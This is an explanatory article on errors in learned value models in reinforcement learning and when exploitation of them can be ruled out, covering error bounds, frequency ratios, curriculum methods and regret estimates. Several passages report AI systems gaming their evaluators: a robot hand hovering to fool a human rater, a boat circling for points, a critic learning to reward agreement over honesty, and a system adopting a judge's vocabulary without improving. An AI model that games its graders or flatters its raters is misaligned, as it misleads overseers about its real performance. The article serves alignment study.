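# Exploitation of Errors in a Learned Value Model, and Whether It Can Be Ruled Out

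## Learned value models and what it means to exploit one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents also learn a value model, which estimates how good a situation is. A chess program's value model scores positions, for example, and a robot's might predict how a grasp will turn out. No value model, however large, is right about every situation. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about how much these errors matter. An agent that misjudges a few rare situations loses little reward unless something makes those situations common, in which case it can lose a great deal.

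### Reward, return and value

At each step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The designers decide what earns it: a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. What the agent tries to maximise is the total over the future, the return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the return from time $t$ onwards as

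$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

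A return belongs to one run, and nobody knows it until the run is over. The value function is its average:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The subscript matters because a state's correct value depends on how the agent will act from there. A chess position that is worth a lot to a grandmaster may be worth little to a beginner who will misplay it, and worth less against a strong opponent than against a weak one. The correct value can therefore change when the agent's policy or its environment changes, even if the estimate does not. Below, $V_\pi$ is the correct value of a state and $\hat V$ is the value model's estimate of it.

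### How a critic learns

The return has a convenient property: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If the estimates were right, the estimate for a state would on average equal the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the state that follows. Temporal-difference learning uses the amount by which this fails. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent makes the update

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,]$$

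The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between two successive predictions, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves to close it. Sutton published the first formal results on such methods in 1988. He pointed out that learning from predictions has the important advantage of taking its training examples directly from the stream of ordinary experience, with no special teacher.

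The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the update with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the highway and expects to need 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck on a narrow road, the driver expects to need another 10. Ten minutes spent and ten still to come make 20, so the temporal-difference error is 5 minutes. With a step size of one half, the estimate for "just left the highway" rises from 15 to 17.5, and the driver can make this correction while still behind the truck. The older alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits for the outcome. The driver gets home, finds that the last stretch took 23 minutes, and raises the estimate by half of the 8-minute error, to 19. (Minutes play the part of rewards here and there is no discounting. An agent that wanted to be home early would count them as negative.)

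The target of the quick correction includes a second estimate, the 10 minutes still to go behind the truck, which was also wrong because the drive took 13 minutes from there. Temporal-difference learning passes estimates back from later states to earlier ones, including any errors, which remain until further visits correct them. But a program can visit only a tiny fraction of backgammon's roughly $10^{20}$ positions. A neural network estimates the values of the rest from their resemblance to positions it has visited, so most of a large value model's estimates are extrapolations.

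In actor-critic methods, the value model is called the critic and the policy is called the actor. The critic's forecast serves as a baseline: actions that turn out better than the forecast become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* justifies having a critic on the grounds that, without a baseline, the signal for changing the policy is so noisy that learning can be slow. Other agents use the value model to choose actions directly. A Q-learning agent learns a value for each action in each state and, apart from some exploration, takes the action with the highest value. An overestimate therefore enters a Q-learning agent's next decision directly, rather than by distorting what an actor learns.

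Game programs of this sort have an explicit value model, so an engineer can read off its number for any position and compare it with how games from that position end. The essay *What Values May an AI Learn?*, which analyses what a critic would come to value, points out that current language models have no separate critic and instead learn to pursue goals starting from human reasoning in text. Whether some part of a language model still functions as a value model is an empirical question, and the discussion of language-model agents covers the evidence. If nobody can find such a part, an observer has to infer value errors from the model's choices, for instance when an agent keeps accepting terms that leave it worse off.

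### Two standards of error

A value error is the gap between the estimate and the correct value, and "correct" has so far meant correct as a forecast of future reward. Designers usually want something else, for which the reward is only a stand-in. Let $W(s)$ be the return that the agent would collect on average, behaving just as it does, if the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted. Then

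$$\hat V(s) - W(s) \;=\; [\hat V(s) - V_\pi(s)] \;+\; [V_\pi(s) - W(s)]$$

The left side is the error relative to the designers' intent. The first bracket on the right is the error relative to future reward, and the second is the flaw in the reward itself. The two brackets can reinforce or cancel each other.

A value model's estimate can be an accurate forecast of reward and still be a poor measure of what the designers wanted. Suppose the designers give an agent one point for every banknote it drops into a cash box, and the box's sensor registers forged notes as real. The agent is about to drop in 100 forged notes, after which the episode ends. The remaining reward is 100, but the worth to the designers is 0. An estimate of 100 would forecast the reward perfectly but overstate the worth to the designers by 100, while an estimate of 0 would match that worth but understate the reward by 100.

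Training treats these two estimates differently. If the estimate starts at 0 and the agent drops in its notes and receives 100 points, a step size of one half moves the estimate to 50. Repeating this moves it to 75, then to 87.5. Each update reduces the error relative to future reward but increases the error relative to the designers' intent. More experience of the same kind makes the second error larger still, because the update does not use $W$.

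*What Values May an AI Learn?* applies the same reasoning to human feedback. The essay imagines a chatbot with a critic, trained from scratch, that reads the internal states of a model of the user and learns to predict the rating a human will give. This critic could learn to score honesty highly to some extent, because people mark down falsehoods they notice. But when a rater misses a falsehood, a pattern in the critic that favours honesty predicts a low rating and the rater gives a high one, so training weakens the pattern. The same happens when a rater marks down a true answer by mistake. A critic that scores agreement with the user's beliefs predicts the ratings better and, according to the essay, is about as simple to learn.

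This is a thought experiment about a system that nobody proposes to build, and the essay warns that what a real network learns may be much messier. It also says that starting from human text probably does a good deal to keep present language models mostly nice. Even so, it seems hard to dispute that training pushes a critic to reproduce raters' predictable errors, because doing so makes its forecasts of their ratings more accurate.

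### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a situation, input or strategy that some process selects because the value model is wrong about it. We can test for this by asking whether it would turn up less often if the value model were corrected at that one point and nothing else changed. If so, the error was part of the reason it turned up, and it was an exploit. If it would turn up just as often, the agent has made an ordinary mistake, however harmful.

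If a chess program overrates a rare endgame, drifts into it during normal play and loses, it has made an ordinary mistake. If an opponent steers for that endgame because the program overrates it, the opponent is exploiting the error, even though the position and the lost point may be identical. The exploiter is whatever selects for the error, and it need not intend anything or know that a value model exists. Even a customer who goes back to the shop that paid too much last time is an exploiter in this sense. Both overestimates and underestimates can be exploited. An overestimate leads the agent to accept things it should refuse, and an underestimate leads it to give up something good for too little.

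In reward hacking, the agent exploits a flaw in its task, whereas exploiting a value model means taking advantage of a flaw in the agent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, of which they had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. In such cases, the agent's value model may be entirely accurate about the reward on offer.

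An agent that seeks out forged banknotes because its cash box gives reward for them is hacking its reward. If a forger brings the notes to the agent because it will accept them, the forger is exploiting the agent. The agent predicts its reward correctly in both cases, so the forger's visit is an exploit only when judged by what the designers intended. A claim about whether a system is exploitable therefore needs a stated standard.

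In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be holding the object. This is reward hacking by the agent. The evaluator also made a value error by rating a failed grasp highly, and training selected the hovering because of that error. An evaluator whose ratings another system learns to maximise is a grader, so reward hacking against a grader with faulty ratings also exploits the grader. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct such attempts, but this requires someone to see the hand from another angle.

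### A shop agent that overvalues one deal

Suppose a software agent runs a shop for used electronics. Each customer proposes one deal, and the agent estimates the profit and accepts if the estimate is above zero. The reward is the profit in dollars, which is also what the owner wants, so the two standards of error agree. No deal affects any later one, so the value of a deal is its expected profit.

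Nearly all deals earn the shop 10 dollars, and the value model forecasts them correctly. The exception is the trade-in of an old camera for a newer one, which loses the shop 20 dollars on average because old cameras tend to need repair. The training records contained no such trade-ins, so the value model extrapolates from ordinary camera sales and forecasts a profit of 10 dollars, a value error of 30 dollars. The owner has stopped training the agent, so the estimate won't change.

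The first 1,000 customers know nothing about how the agent judges deals, and ten of them happen to bring a camera to trade in. The shop earns 9,700 dollars. An agent that refused camera trade-ins would have earned 9,900 dollars, about 2 percent more, a difference an owner could easily overlook. Then customers hear that the shop is generous with old cameras, and 500 of the next 1,000 bring one.

| | Customers who know nothing | Customers who have noticed |
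|---|---|---|
| Camera trade-ins per 1,000 customers | 10 | 500 |
| Profit (dollars) | 9,700 | −5,000 |
| Average value error per deal (dollars) | 0.30 | 15 |
| Largest value error in any deal (dollars) | 30 | 30 |

Both columns use the same value model and differ only in the mix of deals. The shop starts to lose money once more than one customer in three brings a camera. About ten of the 500 trade-ins would have come in anyway and are ordinary mistakes. The other 490 are exploits, though the shop can't tell the two kinds apart at the counter.

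The last row of the table covers only the deals people have brought so far, which also makes it less reassuring than it looks. Customers who have noticed one error can vary the deal, adding a broken lens or a missing charger, and keep whichever version pays them best. They can also bring 50 cameras at once, and if the agent values each one the same way, the shop loses 1,000 dollars in a single visit.

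Exploitation can also come from sources other than customers. The training environment may change so that misjudged situations come up more often, without anyone intending it. The agent's own planner, which generates options and picks those with the highest estimates, can also exploit errors. If the shop agent drew up its own offers and chose the most promising, it would tend to pick overvalued deals without any customer's help. This is known as the optimizer's curse. A system that learns to please a grader will find the grader's mistakes if they increase its reward. Someone can construct an input to mislead the value model, such as a photograph altered so that a scratched camera passes for new. In games, an opponent can train against one fixed player until it finds a strategy that beats it, and exploitability measures how much a player stands to lose to the best such opponent. Language-model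 agents that bargain on someone's behalf may face people and other agents who try one approach after another and repeat whatever works.

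## The assumption that nothing exploits the errors

After the first 1,000 customers, the owner of the used-electronics shop had a reasonable case for leaving the agent alone. The agent's one mistake had cost about 2 percent of the profit, and the owner had no reason to think that the next 1,000 customers would be any different. Put generally, the argument that slightly wrong values are good enough goes like this:

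1. On average over the training distribution (the situations met in training, with their frequencies), the value model's errors are small.
2. The situations that the system meets later resemble those of training.
3. Nothing selects those later situations for the value model's errors.
4. Therefore the system's behaviour stays close to what its designers wanted.

The premise that nothing selects for the errors is the assumption of no exploitation. It is easy to leave out, because the claim of resemblance seems to cover it already. But a system can meet nearly the same mix of situations as in training and still do very badly, if something has chosen the few that differ. (The alignment researcher Alex Turner has defended imperfect values, and the discussion of planning takes up his case.)

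### How a system comes to have slightly wrong values

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers trained systems that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some objective. The designers choose the training objective, but nobody writes the system's own objective, which is whatever training happened to find that produced good results. In this report's terms, the learned objective is a value model, and its departures from the training objective are value errors.

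Hubinger and colleagues call a system robustly aligned if its learned objective agrees with the training objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but may differ on future data. They imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. It gets a reward for reaching a door, but an agent that valued reaching red things would get the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the red objects as competently as it used to head for the doors.

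This is a case of proxy alignment, in which the system pursues something that correlates with the training objective during training. A cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor works well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. One whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner works well until it comes across the soil in a potted plant, which it can also vacuum up. In approximate alignment, the learned objective only roughly matches the training objective because the system can't represent that objective exactly.

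Approximately aligned and proxy-aligned systems can look equally good in training but differ greatly in how exploitable their errors are. An approximately aligned system may be slightly wrong almost everywhere, so no single situation is worth seeking out. A proxy-aligned system may have no error in training but an enormous error wherever the proxy differs from the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect proxies. First, training selects systems by their behaviour, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour do equally well. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp, and nothing else does, a system that values button presses and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can. Second, a proxy can save computation. People dislike pain for its own sake, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed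 toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing years later. These arguments are conceptual and concern hypothetical systems, and they wrote that no complete theory yet explained which systems would turn out pseudo-aligned.

Some hopeful views of training don't depend on slightly wrong values being good enough. *Alignment By Default* gives roughly a 10 percent chance that ordinary deep learning leads to AI aligned with human values, and in its good case the AI pursues a basically correct model of those values. One reason the essay gives for wanting this accuracy is that AI systems may design their own successors, and errors may grow along the way. For example, a system that tries to look as if it is doing what people want would design a successor that is better at keeping up that appearance.

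### A limit on every error

Suppose that the value error is at most $e$ in every state, which is a uniform bound. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state to an agent that acts as well as possible from there on. A greedy agent looks one step ahead and takes the action for which the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state is highest. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an earlier result by Bertsekas. They proved that if $\hat V$ is within $e$ of $V^*$ in every state, then the greedy agent's expected loss, compared with acting as well as possible, is at most

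$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent takes a worse action only if its estimated value is at least as high as the best action's. The estimate can be at most $\gamma e$ too high for the worse action and at most $\gamma e$ too low for the best one, so a single bad choice reduces the return by at most $2\gamma e$. If the agent chooses badly at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most $2\gamma e\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, which equals the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, each choice can lose up to 0.0198 and the discount factors add up to 100, so the total loss is at most 1.98, out of a possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

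The result still holds if the immediate reward the agent uses is also off by up to $a$ at each step, but the limit rises by $2a/(1-\gamma)$. With $a = 0.01$, it becomes 3.98. So if someone can bound both errors relative to what the designers intended, the guarantee also applies to what they intended.

Frequencies do not appear anywhere in this formula. The limit holds from every starting state, and an exploiter who puts the agent in the worst one still can't make it lose more. A uniform bound therefore makes the assumption of no exploitation unnecessary, as long as the exploiter chooses only where the agent starts and leaves the rules of the environment alone. (An opponent who changes strategy changes $V^*$ itself, which can make $e$ larger.)

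Nobody can measure $e$ without knowing $V^*$, which is what the value model is supposed to estimate. Singh and Yee instead bound $e$ using a gap that can be computed, the one between a state's estimate and the best estimate obtained by looking one step ahead. If this gap is at most $d$ in every state, $e$ is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. But with $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that only limits $e$ to 1 and the loss to 198, which is no help when an agent can lose at most 100.

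An agent with a small loss may also fail completely. Singh and Yee point out that if the only aim is to reach a goal, heavy discounting can make the difference in value between reaching it and never reaching it tiny. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.001 now, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.001.

A uniform bound on the error is hard to obtain in large problems. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, explains that most learning methods minimise the average absolute or squared error, and that they often achieve a small average error but a large maximum error. Some methods do aim for uniform bounds, and these are relevant to whether exploits can be ruled out.

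### An average error and the frequency ratio

Let $\mu(s)$ be the frequency of a state in training, $\rho(s)$ its frequency later on, and $h(s)$ the size of the value error there. Then

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,h(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s \mu(s)\,h(s), \qquad C = \max_s \frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Each term on the left is the matching term in the right-hand sum multiplied by $\rho(s)/\mu(s)$, the ratio of a state's new frequency to its old one. The largest value of this ratio is $C$, so the average error can grow by a factor of up to $C$. If a state never occurred in training, as with the blue doors in the maze, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

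Munos, in *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, builds this ratio into a bound on the agent's loss. The bound is for approximate value iteration, a method that improves a value model in repeated rounds and makes a fresh fitting error in each. If the average absolute error per round is at most $\varepsilon$, the loss in the long run is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; C\,\varepsilon$$

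If $\varepsilon$ is instead the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, then $\sqrt{C}$ replaces $C$. The new frequencies in this $C$ are those of the states the agent could reach under any sequence of policies, with later steps weighted less, so the ratio accounts for whatever the agent might learn to do.

Suppose a million equally likely states are all worth 0, and the value model is right about all but ten of them, which it overvalues by 100 each. The average error is 0.001. If no single error exceeded 0.001, the greedy agent could lose at most 0.198. But anyone who can steer the agent into the ten states can take almost 100 from it at each entry, because the agent expects to get 100 back. Each of the ten states now turns up once in ten encounters instead of once in a million. That is a frequency ratio of 100,000, which raises the average error to $100{,}000 \times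 0.001 = 100$.

An exploiter doesn't need complete control to do damage:

| Share of encounters in the ten states | Frequency ratio | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (as in training) | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 100 |

If the bad states make up just 1 percent of encounters, the average error is 1,000 times as large as in training, even though the other 99 percent of encounters look just as they did then. Testing beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem either, because a test on 10,000 random states misses all ten bad ones about nine times out of ten.

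The ratio alone does not settle how much damage a change does, because it also matters which states have become more frequent. An exact formula for the change in the average error is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)h(s) - \sum_s \mu(s)h(s) \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_\mu\!\left(\frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s)},\, h(s)\right)$$

The right side is the covariance, over the training distribution, between how much more frequent a state has become and how wrong the value model is about it. Suppose someone picks ten of the million states at random, without regard to the errors, and sends the agent only there. The frequency ratio is again 100,000, and the new situations look nothing like the old mix, but the expected error is still 0.001. By contrast, changing only 1 percent of encounters makes the expected error 1,000 times larger if the change targets the errors. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that there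 is no exploiter, meaning anything that makes the frequency ratio large where the value model is wrong.

A finer analysis might still make the average error useful, since the largest ratio is a pessimistic measure that a single state can determine. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, showed that the loss depends on the expected value of the squared ratio, not its maximum.

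Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound of this sort for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and a language model then learns to write responses the reward model rates highly. Tang and colleagues multiply the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data by a coverage coefficient, the square root of the average squared frequency ratio. They call this coefficient an amplification factor.

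The root-mean-square error over the million states is 0.316. If the agent visits only the ten bad states, the coefficient is 316, and the product is again 100. The finer measure helps when the frequencies shift mildly or in only a few places, but it doesn't protect against an exploiter with full control.

All of these are upper limits, so they leave open whether a better method could avoid the loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that sometimes no method can. They study methods that use a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ to choose among a language model's responses. Let $C^*$ measure how much more often a better policy would give its responses than the language model does. For any such method, there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$. Good responses that are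 rare under the language model are therefore hard to pick out reliably, even if the reward model is accurate on average.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the difficulty to first estimating the objective from data and then optimising it. The optimised policy produces a new distribution of responses, and accurate predictions on the old distribution do not guarantee good behaviour on the new one.

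### Exploiters with no intent, and exploiters with no reach

A natural environment doesn't respond to an agent's errors. Storms don't become more frequent because a delivery drone underestimates their danger, so they are not exploits. They can still do harm, because value models tend to be most wrong about situations that were rare in training. A move towards such situations can raise the average error even though nothing selected for it. If a company trains its drones in a mild region and then sells them in a stormy one, the covariance is positive by accident.

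Cases like this still require the premise that later situations resemble those of training. They are also simpler to remedy than cases involving an exploiter, because the company can retrain the drones on storms and the weather will not adapt to exploit their remaining errors.

Selection can find a weakness without anyone looking for it. Suppose a software agent reads a company's email and sometimes accepts offers. One wording in 100,000 makes it accept a bad offer. Senders try wordings at random. Each week they double their use of any wording that makes them money and send the rest as often as before. After 17 weeks, more than half of all messages use the wording that makes money. If the company corrected the agent's judgement of that wording, the wording would stop making money and stop spreading, so it passes the test for an exploit.

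Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about language models, that keeping the outputs that score highly can be enough to concentrate on an evaluator's mistakes. Wahi describes a production system that had to identify defects and explain its findings, with a judge scoring the explanations. One revision of the system's prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This is one incident, from Wahi's own earlier work, but it shows that an exploit can require very little understanding.

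An exploiter may also intend harm but have little opportunity to do it. Someone who can only draw $n$ candidates at random and present the one that the value model rates highest can raise a candidate's frequency at most $n$-fold. In 100 draws from the million states, the chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones is about 0.1 percent, and the average error rises to only 0.1. With 100,000 draws, that chance is 63 percent.

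Taking few draws protects a system only if its exploitable errors are rare. If one state in 100 were bad, 100 draws would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one bad state. Wahi warns that methods should not be ranked by how far they can move a system from its starting behaviour, since a small move is enough when the exploit is close by. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues chose the candidate answer that a reward model rated highest, and found that accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

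The environment can limit how often an exploiter visits misjudged states. Munos describes a row of $N$ cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent starts in a random cell and always heads left, then after $m$ steps it is at most $1 + 0.9m$ times as likely to be in the leftmost cell as at the start. Averaged over time with a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is about 90, whether the row has a thousand cells or a million. In an $N$-state environment where some policy sends the agent from every state straight to the same one, the ratio is $N$. In the row, the agent has to walk to the misjudged cell, and it may have already collected most of its discounted reward by the time it arrives.

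Finally, some errors do no harm even when something seeks them out. Wahi notes that a value model that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The shop agent would lose nothing by forecasting a profit of 40 dollars on a deal that earns 10, because it accepts the deal either way. Errors can even help. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans usefully until it learns otherwise.

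Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the harm from a fixed error can depend on the starting point. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy pushes happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to 0. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25.

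Neth uses the example against an argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that optimising an incomplete measure eventually does harm. He points out that their theorem guarantees harm only when something the measure leaves out can fall far enough. In his example, beauty can't fall below 0, which limits the damage.

Whether an error is harmless also depends on how the agent uses its estimates. The shop agent that forecasts 40 dollars on a 10-dollar deal is safe while it can only accept or refuse. If the owner lets it bargain, it may pay up to 30 dollars too much to get the deal, and a customer who notices has a reason to return and exploit the error again.

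## How training corrects or preserves exploitable errors

The shop agent kept losing money on old cameras because its owner had stopped training it. Suppose instead that it keeps learning. At first it expects to earn 10 dollars on each camera trade-in, but each one loses 20. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate falls from 10 to 7, then to 4.3, 1.87 and −0.32. After four trade-ins the agent starts refusing them, and the shop has lost 80 dollars.

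An environment that exploits an error also produces the low reward that corrects it. When customers know nothing about the agent, one in 100 brings a camera, and the correction takes about 400 customers. It is fifty times as fast, taking about eight customers, when they have noticed the mistake and half of them bring a camera. If nobody ever brought a camera, the error would stay.

Training corrects an exploitable error only if the agent is still learning, can withstand the losses it learns from, and gets less reward when it is exploited. If an agent earns a point for each banknote it receives, a forger who brings it counterfeit notes raises its reward, so training strengthens the error.

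### Options the agent never tries

When an agent learns from its own choices, those choices determine which of its errors it discovers. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two options. The agent knows the first is worth 1.0. The second is worth 1.5, but the agent estimates it at 0.8 and has never tried it. If the agent always takes the option with the higher estimate, it takes the first every time and never sees evidence that this is a mistake. After 1,000 choices, it has given up 500 in value.

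If the two numbers are swapped, the second option is worth 0.8 and the agent estimates it at 1.5. The error is the same size, but now the agent tries the option. With a step size of one half, two tries lower the estimate to 1.15 and then 0.975, and the agent goes back to the first option, having lost 0.4 in total. An overestimate of 0.175 remains, because correction stops once the error no longer changes the choice. If the first option disappeared, the agent might still pay up to 0.975 for the second, which is worth 0.8.

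Denrell and March described this asymmetry in 2001 and named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. A learner that avoids an option after a bad result stops collecting the evidence that would show whether the result was bad luck.

Bad luck can turn even a roughly correct estimate into a lasting error. Suppose the second option pays 3 or 0 with equal probability, so that it is worth 1.5, and the agent starts with an estimate of 1.6. If the first try pays 0, the estimate falls to 0.8 and the agent never tries the option again. If it pays 3, the estimate rises to 2.3 and the agent tries again. But two zeros in a row reduce any estimate that starts below 3 to less than 0.75, so every such agent eventually gives up the better option, on average within six tries. A smaller step size delays this but does not prevent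 it.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing at random. An agent that chooses at random one time in ten will try the second option about once in 20 choices. If that option reliably gives a reward of 1.5, one try raises the estimate from 0.8 to 1.15, and the agent switches. But designers often reduce exploration once a system is in use, and some options are too dangerous to try.

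The asymmetry also affects how long someone can keep exploiting an error. Suppose the shop agent values a box of old lenses at 5 dollars, although it would sell for 50. A collector offers 6 dollars, and the agent accepts and earns slightly more than it expected. Its reward doesn't show that it missed out on another 44 dollars. The collector can therefore keep making such deals, whereas each deal that exploits an overestimate corrects the agent's estimate a little.

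### Training environments that look for weaknesses

Designers can also disturb errors on purpose. In many training environments, a program generates a new maze or game level for each episode, and the agent usually gets these levels at random. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, instead send the agent back to the levels its critic was most wrong about. After each episode, their method works out a surprise for every step $t$:

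$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error at step $t$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later errors. The surprise measures how much better or worse the rest of the episode went than the critic predicted. The level's score is the average absolute value of $A_t$ over the episode.

The method then ranks the levels by score and replays each with a probability proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for their main tests, which gives the top level 1,024 times the weight of the next. They reserved a tenth of the replays for levels the agent had not played recently, because old scores describe an earlier version of the critic. With 200 training levels, the level with the largest error gets about 90 percent of the replays, or 180 times its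 share under random selection. If the critic were right about that level, the method would rarely choose it. By the definition used here, the method is an exploiter, although its designers want it to help the agent.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 16 video games, training agents on 200 levels of each game and testing them on new ones. The average test score was 28 percent higher than with random selection, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. Combining the method with a technique that varies the game's images raised the average gain to 76 percent. The gains appeared only when the method used both the scores and the time since the last visit. This fits the hot stove effect, since the agent would otherwise never replay a level with an outdated low score.

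They explain the gains by noting that a critic tends to be most wrong about levels the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. On a level the agent always fails, the critic soon learns to expect failure, and the level's score falls. The method can therefore neglect a level that a better policy would solve.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, select for regret instead, which is how much less the agent earns on a level than the best possible policy would. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three programs together:

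1. An adversary builds a level, for example by placing the start, the goal and the walls of a maze.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent that the designers want to train, and a second agent, the antagonist, each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it.

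An adversary rewarded simply for making the protagonist fail would build mazes with no route to the goal. PAIRED gives no reward for such a maze, because the antagonist fails too. On a human-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against the first kind of adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 percent. The PAIRED agents did clearly better than the others but still failed most of the time.

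Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can have over the levels the adversary can build. In this equilibrium, the protagonist can't do better by changing its policy, and neither can the adversary and antagonist acting together. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that, with suitable rewards, such a protagonist can solve every solvable level. An exploiter restricted to levels the adversary can build then couldn't make it fail where success was possible. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach such an equilibrium.

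The original Prioritized Level Replay has no guarantee of this kind, but *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modifies it so that it has one at equilibrium. In the modified version, the agent plays new random levels only to score them and learns only from the levels it replays.

### What the scores measure

Nobody knows the best policy for a complex level, so these methods have to estimate regret. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which play went better than the critic predicted, counting any shortfall as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's estimate from the highest return the agent has had on the level.

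Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss give high scores to the levels that an agent solves sometimes but not always, where it has the most to learn. On 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the agent had to learn, and it correlated slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but it also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the cause is the critic, which can't estimate values well when the robot sees little of its surroundings.

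They proposed scoring each level by $p(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score, which they call learnability, is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with the established methods on four tasks. In single-robot navigation, where they could approximate true regret closely, selecting for regret worked about as well as selecting for learnability, so the weakness of the established methods seems to come from poor estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still lists the two older scores as the typical choice.

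The formulas themselves are another obstacle to finding exploitable errors. For example, two levels might each have a single decision and a return of 0 or 1. On the first, a chance level, the agent gets 1 half the time whatever it does, and the critic correctly estimates 0.5. On the second, an overvalued level, the agent succeeded once but now always fails, and the critic still estimates 1.

| | Chance level | Overvalued level |
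|---|---|---|
| Value error | 0 | 1 |
| True regret | 0 | 1 |
| Average size of the critic's surprise (original Prioritized Level Replay) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Positive value loss | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the original score ranks the overvalued level higher. The three later scores give that level a score of zero, even though it is the one where the critic's estimate is wrong.

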